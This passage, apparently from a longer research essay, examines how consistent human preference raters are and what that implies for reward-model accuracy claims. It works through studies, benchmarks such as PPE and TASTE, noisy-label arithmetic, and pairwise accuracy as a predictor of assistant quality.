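| Feng and colleagues, varied answers | Different people | None | Better answer | 85.5% consistent |
| Feng and colleagues, similar answers | Different people | None | Better answer | 66.8% consistent |

The 68% in the first row and the 66.8% in the last come from studies with different people and different questions, so they don't show that people agree with themselves no more than with others. In the SAGE results alone, the conflicts more than doubled when the answers were of similar quality, which shows how much the material matters. The similarity ratings are the most stable, probably because the delay was short and because it is easier to say how alike two responses are than which one is better.

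### What demographics and culture explain

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether age, gender or country can predict lasting differences between raters. They used eight datasets, most of them ratings of how safe, offensive or harmful content is. They first estimated how much raters differed in their general level of ratings, and then how much of that variance disappeared when they added the raters' backgrounds to the statistical model.

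Accounting for demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) reduced the variance between raters by 5.25% on average. Accounting for cultural zones, which group countries by values and history, reduced it by 5.08% on average, with a range of 0.4% to 18.4% across datasets. The highest figure comes from CulturalFrames, where raters from each culture judged their own set of items, so differences between the items may have affected the result. Without CulturalFrames, the average for culture is 3.2%.

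Most of the other 95% is lasting differences between individuals with similar backgrounds, not noise. In this type of model, the variance between raters describes how far each person's ratings tend to lie above or below other people's across many items, while variation from one rating to the next goes into a separate residual. For example, two women of the same age from the same country can differ consistently in how easily content offends them.

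An example from Homan and colleagues shows how a large gap between groups can leave most of the variation unexplained. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully goes along with it. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Yet race accounts for only about 11% of the variance in these 48 labels, because seven of the Black raters did not call the conversation unsafe and nine of the White raters did. (With one label per person, the remaining 89% does include noise.)

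Homan and colleagues report a much larger share in their own models, where demographics and the phase of data collection explain 28% to 30% of the variance. But this is a share of all the variance in the ratings, not just the variance between raters. Ratings also differed most between phases, which had different raters and partly different conversations. Adding demographics and phase to a model that already had terms for each rater and conversation raised the explained share only from 59% to 60%.

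Even the variance that Saakyan and colleagues explain matters little for preference labels, because it concerns only how strict raters are in general. The important question is whether groups favor different responses, and Saakyan and colleagues have some evidence of this kind for safety. They divided countries into four groups by cultural values and looked for items that were probably unsafe according to exactly one group. With a probability threshold of 50%, about 10% of items in most datasets qualified, but only about 3% did with a threshold of 70%.

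Demographic data are therefore a poor substitute for rater IDs. A developer who records only age, gender and country can correct for some differences between groups but will miss most of the lasting differences between individual raters.

### How researchers measure private taste

Psychologists faced the same problem with beauty. People's average ratings of faces are very reliable, which led many researchers to conclude that people largely share one standard. In 2006, Johannes Hönekopp pointed out that averages over many raters are reliable even when individuals differ a lot. Hönekopp had people rate the same faces more than once, which made it possible to separate private taste from noise:

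private share of taste = rater × face / (face + rater × face)

In three experiments, private taste was about as important as shared taste, so it made up close to half of the two combined. This calculation leaves out noise, so the result describes people's lasting preferences rather than their individual ratings.

In 2020, Joel Martinez, Friederike Funk and Alexander Todorov examined how such estimates depend on the method. Researchers have to decide whether to count a rater's general tendency to give high ratings as private taste. The rater could actually find faces more attractive than others do, or could only be using the scale differently. Researchers don't face this decision with pairwise choices.

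The same share can also be calculated from correlations. Ratings of how dominant faces look correlated at 0.37 between people and 0.62 within a person, so the share is (0.62 − 0.37)/0.62, or 40%. For the cause-and-effect annotations, kappas of 0.58 between people and 0.81 within a person give 28%.

For preference labels, the private share probably varies more than this across kinds of prompts. It could be close to zero for arithmetic, while for poems it could be close to the figure for faces.

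### The missing study

Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice. Other studies have part of the design needed to measure lasting differences between raters. In Aroyo and colleagues' DICES-350, every rater judged every conversation, but only once. In the memory study, people judged pairs more than once, but no two people judged the same pairs. In the kidney study, people judged shared pairs, with repeats and with the options placed on random sides, but only six pairs were repeated and none of them involves an AI response.

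A study of preference labels would need to combine these features.

| Feature | Reason |
|---|---|
| Every rater judges every pair | Separates shared preferences from individual ones |
| Raters judge all pairs again one to two weeks later | Separates lasting preferences from noise, with less help from memory |
| Raters also repeat some pairs within a session | Shows how much of the change happens between sessions |
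| The sides are swapped for half of the repeats | Measures side bias |
| Some pairs come from one model and others from different models | Shows how the result depends on how similar the responses are |
| Raters may report a tie, but then also pick a side | Allows comparison with datasets that allow ties and those that don't |
| Labels from suspect raters stay in the data, with a flag | Shows how filtering changes the result |

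For example, 40 raters could each judge 100 pairs twice, in separate sessions, and judge 20 of them a third time within one of those sessions, giving 8,800 labels. If test-retest agreement has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across raters, 40 raters would estimate the average for the whole pool with a standard error of about 1.6 points. With 20 raters, the standard error would be 2.2 points, however many pairs they judged.

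The cost depends mostly on how carefully people read. In the SAGE study, a comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers varied in quality and 10.4 minutes when they were similar. At $14 an hour, the memory study's pay rate, 8,800 comparisons would cost between $15,000 and $21,000. Each rater would work for 27 to 38 hours, so the researchers would have to spread each round of judgments over several days.

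If raters repeat their own labels barely more often than they match each other's, a developer's budget is better spent on averaging labels from several raters than on modeling each rater, but if they repeat their own much more often, a reward model trained on pooled labels misses a lot of stable preference. The result may also differ between types of prompt within one dataset. A developer could then average the labels on factual questions and model individual raters on requests for poems.

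## What human agreement says about reward model accuracy claims

Developers have compared reward model accuracy with human agreement since 2020, usually with one figure for each. The comparison is informative only if both figures are computed on the same pairs, with the same treatment of ties and against the same target, and often they aren't.

### The first reward models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on people's preferences between summaries. On pairs of news summaries, their larger reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers (2022) agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The reward model matched 72.4% of labels from people who had supplied its training data. When trained without some of those people's labels, it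 matched 69.6% of the labels from the people left out.

The same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic released the crowdworkers' labels. The ordinary reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues later trained on the helpfulness labels matched 72.6% of them.

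The table applies the earlier limits on accuracy against one rater's label.

| | Human agreement | Accuracy ceiling | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, 2020 | 66.9% | 66.9% to 79.1% | 66.5% |
| InstructGPT, labelers in training data | 72.6% | 72.6% to 83.6% | 72.4% |
| InstructGPT, labelers left out | 72.6% | 72.6% to 83.6% | 69.6% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 63% | At least 63% | 72.6% |

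OpenAI's reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler would have. Their accuracy could have been anywhere from just below the highest achievable level to 14 percentage points below it, and we can't narrow that range using the agreement figures.

The Anthropic row has no upper limit because the 63% is the agreement between two different groups, researchers and crowdworkers. Crowdworkers could agree perfectly with each other and still differ from the researchers, and a model could then predict the crowdworkers perfectly. The lower limit still holds because a model could imitate a researcher.

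We can also turn the formula around. If a model matches one random rater's label with a given accuracy, then raters must agree with each other at least this often:

agreement ≥ ½ + ½ × (2 × accuracy − 1)²

An accuracy of 72.6% means that Anthropic's crowdworkers would agree with each other on at least 60% of the helpfulness pairs.

### Current benchmarks

Many test sets have no human agreement figure. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), whose preference part has 16,038 votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. Each comparison has only one vote, so agreement between users can't be measured. The accuracy score leaves out ties. In 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2's developers reported that their best version matched 79.8% of these votes. By the formula above, a score that high requires users to agree with each other at least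 68% of the time. The most comparable published agreement figure is MT-Bench's 81%, which also leaves out ties, but those raters judged different questions and older models.

PPE also has a correctness part, which tests whether the reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one. Because the answers are verified, rater disagreement doesn't limit accuracy on this part. Frick and colleagues found that the best reward model averaged 69% across five subjects, while always picking the longer answer averaged 46%. Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 87.2% a year later. It also scored 86.5% on RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark in which most questions require picking the one good response out of four.

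Two benchmarks from 2026 are named TASTE. One is the graphic-design dataset discussed earlier. The other, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests whether AI models can choose between proposals for AI safety research.

| Benchmark | Target | Guessing | Score | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, preferences | One user's vote | 50% | 79.8% (2025) | None |
| PPE, correctness | Verified answer | 50% | 87.2% (2025) | Not needed |
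| RewardBench 2 | One good response among four | 25% | 86.5% (2025) | Not needed |
| TASTE, graphic design | Majority of five designers | 50% | 61.1% (2026) | 60% |
| TASTE, safety proposals | One confident researcher | 50% | 60% (August 2026) | 77% |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable. A reward model with 80% accuracy on PPE's preferences may be close to the ceiling, whereas 87% on verified answers leaves 13 points that better models could gain.

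### What each claim requires

To show that a model has matched humans, researchers have to score a person the same way they score the model. If the target is one rater's label, two votes per pair are enough, because the second rater's vote serves as the human prediction. If the target is a majority vote, the person being scored can't be one of the voters, so a panel of three requires a fourth rater.

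A claim that a reward model has beaten humans can mean that it predicts labels better than another person does, or that it judges responses better than people do. The first claim needs the same data as a claim that the model matches humans. The second needs answers from outside the group of raters, such as a computer-checked solution. Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model beat Anthropic's researchers at predicting labels, if the researchers' 63% agreement with crowdworkers also holds on its test pairs. But the researchers may have been right in many of the cases where they disagreed with the crowdworkers.

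To show that a reward model has room to improve, researchers need a ceiling on its accuracy. Apart from sampling error, a score below the human agreement rate is enough to show that the model can improve. If the score is between the agreement rate and the ceiling's upper limit, whether the model can improve depends on how disagreement is spread over the pairs. Estimating that spread takes at least four votes per pair.

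| Claim | Target | Ties and filtering | Votes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts labels as well as a person, or better | The same for model and person | The same for model and person | Two for a single label, four for a majority of three |
| Judges better than people | An answer from outside the group of raters | Only pairs with a right answer | None if the answer is verified |
| Has room to improve | The one behind the model's score | The same for ceiling and score | Two for a range, four or more to narrow it |

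### Models that match people more than people match each other

In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), two AI judges agreed with a human rater about 64% of the time, while the two human raters agreed with each other only 44% of the time. The paper presents a system in which AI agents debate ideas for research on language processing. The raters, both researchers, ranked its proposals and those of three other systems on ten topics. They used five criteria, such as novelty and feasibility, and could call a tie. The AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, compared the same proposals in pairs.

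| | Two people | AI judge and person |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 44.0% | 63.7% to 65.0% |
| One calls a tie, the other has a preference | 46.0% | About 25% to 29% |
| Opposite preferences | 10.0% | 7.3% to 10.0% |

Nearly all of the 20-point lead comes from ties. The two people preferred opposite proposals in 10% of comparisons, and an AI judge and a person did so about as often. If we drop every comparison in which either person called a tie, their agreement could be as high as 44/54 = 81%. (It would be lower if some of the matching verdicts were ties.)

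An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without having better judgment. Suppose two people have identical opinions, but the first calls a tie whenever the difference is small, which is half the time, and the second never calls a tie. They give the same verdict on 50% of comparisons. An AI judge with the same opinions that never calls a tie will match the first person 50% of the time and the second 100% of the time, for an average of 75%.

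Any judge's average agreement with two people is also limited, because the judge can match both when they agree but at most one when they don't. With 44% human agreement, the maximum average is 44% + 56%/2 = 72%. The AI judges were therefore about 7 to 8 points below the maximum, although they were 20 points above human agreement.

Something similar may have happened in 2020 with people instead of AI judges. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference could be chance, given the margins of error (2 and 4 points), but it is what we'd expect if the labelers were more consistent than the researchers.

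### Choosing between safety research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 prompts. They recruited ten AI safety researchers, and four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

Researchers who hadn't talked to each other initially agreed on 53% of the preferences implied by their scores, barely more than chance. No model could have matched more than about 62% of such labels. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% when the researcher who supplied the label reported strong confidence, but fell when they reported weak or medium confidence.

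The final benchmark has 92 pairs. In each one, a single researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs. These rules removed most of the disagreement, but the benchmark now measures how well a model predicts the clear preferences of confident researchers. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels.

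Baig, Joren and Benton calculated the 77% human agreement figure from separate scores for each proposal, not from direct choices between the two. For each proposal, they used the score of a researcher who had not discussed it with the person behind the label, and counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. The two scores often came from different people, so a strict researcher may have scored the better proposal and a lenient one the worse. In a direct choice, one person would judge both proposals, so this difference in leniency would not affect the result. Their post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also gives a more common measure, based on researchers who scored both proposals, which shows 83% agreement but covers only 50 pairs.

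The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of the pairs. It trailed the researchers by a margin that depends on which pairs are counted.

| Pairs counted | Researchers | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported (85 pairs for researchers, 92 for the model) | 77% | 60% |
| The 85 pairs without a tie | 77% | 61% |
| All 92 pairs, with a tie counting as half right | 75% | 60% |
| The 52 pairs without the four most common proposals | About 70% | 62% |

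The gap shrinks from 17 points to 8 in the last row. With so few pairs, an 8-point gap could easily be chance. The human figure also depends on which pairs the researchers removed to stop a few proposals from dominating. When they removed pairs at random instead, it ranged from 70% to 82%.

Fable 5 may not be able to do the task at all. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, we would expect the best to score about 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is harder to explain by luck.

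Some direct evidence suggests that the models have room to improve. The rubric told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but models given the same rubric did so anyway. When both proposals came from the same prompt, Fable 5 was right on 31% of pairs with the prompt visible and 47% with it hidden, although there were only 18 such pairs. Kimi K3's accuracy rose from 59% to 66% when it also had examples of the researchers' earlier judgments. Models often used these examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. This is a sensible way to predict one person's labels, but doing it well is little evidence that a model can recognize good research.

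Another objection is that the labels may have been made too quickly. Researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough time for people or models to form a considered opinion. If it wasn't, a model that thought harder than the researchers might be marked wrong for disagreeing with them.

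Claude Opus 5 (51%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (48%) scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. But with 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

### How random errors compress differences

Suppose each pair has a better response, but a quarter of the test labels are flipped at random. A model that is right on 90% of pairs matches the label when it is right and the label is correct, or when both are wrong:

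0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70

| True accuracy | Accuracy against the noisy labels |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% |

The model with 80% accuracy makes twice as many mistakes as the one with 90%, but they appear only five points apart when scored against these labels. Halving the difference also means that a test needs about four times as many pairs to detect it. If the two models make mistakes independently, a test needs roughly 200 pairs with correct labels to detect the difference four times out of five, or roughly 800 pairs with these labels.

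Two raters who are each right 75% of the time and make random errors agree with each other on 62.5% of pairs. Both models score higher than that, and in this case they are more accurate than the raters. This conclusion holds only if the errors are random, not if they come from a bias that the raters and the model share.

### Keeping only unanimous pairs

Test designers can reduce this noise by keeping only pairs on which all raters agreed. The two invented datasets from earlier both have 73% pairwise agreement. Suppose a model picks the more popular response 70% of the time when there is one.

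| | Mixed dataset | Even dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against one random label | 59% | 64% |
| Accuracy on pairs with a 5–0 vote | 69% | 70% |
| Share of pairs kept | 49% | 42% |

The scores rise by 10 and 6 points, although the model hasn't changed. In the even dataset, raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, so the remaining pairs are no different from those removed, and filtering only makes the labels more reliable. In the mixed dataset, filtering removes nearly all the pairs where people have no common preference. The score then measures how well the model predicts a common preference where one exists, but not whether it can identify pairs without one.

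Real test sets probably combine both effects. The small network trained on designers' choices was right on 61% of all pairs and 65% of unanimous ones.

Filtering also makes the human agreement rate meaningless if it is calculated from the same votes used to filter, because raters agree on every unanimous pair by definition. A fair comparison needs new votes from people who had no part in the selection. The safety-proposal benchmark largely meets this requirement, because it selects pairs by one researcher's scores and measures agreement with others. But Baig, Joren and Benton also checked their selection rules against the same ten researchers' agreement, so a new group might agree somewhat less.

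### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the assistant

Developers care about a reward model's accuracy because they expect a more accurate one to produce a better assistant. To test this, Frick and colleagues trained copies of one language model, each with a different reward model, and had Chatbot Arena users vote on the resulting assistants. Among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with a worse assistant. They designed PPE to use measures that follow users' votes more closely.

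One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy measures performance on typical pairs, while training favors the responses with the highest scores. Suppose one response in 100 is bad but gets a very high score. Such responses appear in only 2% of random pairs, so they hardly affect accuracy. But if a developer generates 32 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 28% chance of keeping a bad one. Frick and colleagues saw this kind of failure on a programming test, where many reward models picked worse answers as the number of options grew.

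Noam Razin and colleagues identified another reason in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training speed depends on how far apart they are.

| | Worst response | Middle response | Best response | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 100% |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |

Training with reward model 1, which is always right, changes the assistant very slowly, while training with reward model 2 quickly teaches it to avoid the worst response. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model trains an assistant very slowly if it gives that assistant's responses similar scores. The same reward model may work well for one assistant and badly for another, because the two produce different responses.

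Disagreement between raters can contribute to this problem. If 90% of raters prefer a response, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score advantage of 2.2. If a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random, only 70% of labels favor it and the advantage shrinks to 0.85. The preferred response still scores higher, so accuracy against clean labels need not fall. A developer can multiply all the scores by a constant to compensate, but a single constant can't correct scores that are compressed more for some kinds of prompt than for others.

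Reward models are also used to select training data from a large pool of responses to many prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that pairwise accuracy can be misleading here too. Suppose a reward model scores two responses to one prompt 2 and 1, and two responses to another prompt 5 and 4. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring half will keep both responses to the second prompt. If we subtract each prompt's average, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts, and the developer keeps one response from each. Pairwise accuracy is the same in both cases, because subtracting the same number from both responses to a prompt doesn't change which one scores higher.

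Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. One version learned each prompt's average rating and the rating differences between its responses, while the other learned only the differences. Each version selected the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Model size and training | Pairwise accuracy | Average rating of selected responses |
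|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, differences only | 74.2% | 0.095 lower |
| 0.6 billion parameters, with prompt averages | 73.4% | – |
| 1.7 billion parameters, differences only | 76.1% | 0.118 lower |
| 1.7 billion parameters, with prompt averages | 75.3% | – |

The version with the higher pairwise accuracy selected worse responses at both sizes. In another test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six existing reward models and adjusted each score by subtracting the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. Responses selected at random had an average rating of 2.83, and those selected by the original scores averaged between 3.20 and 3.33. The adjustment left every pairwise choice unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

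Sorting by the human ratings themselves would give 3.73, but this isn't a realistic target because only one person rated each response, so the top 30% includes responses that happened to get a lenient rater. The experiments also measure the quality of the selected data, not of an assistant trained on it.
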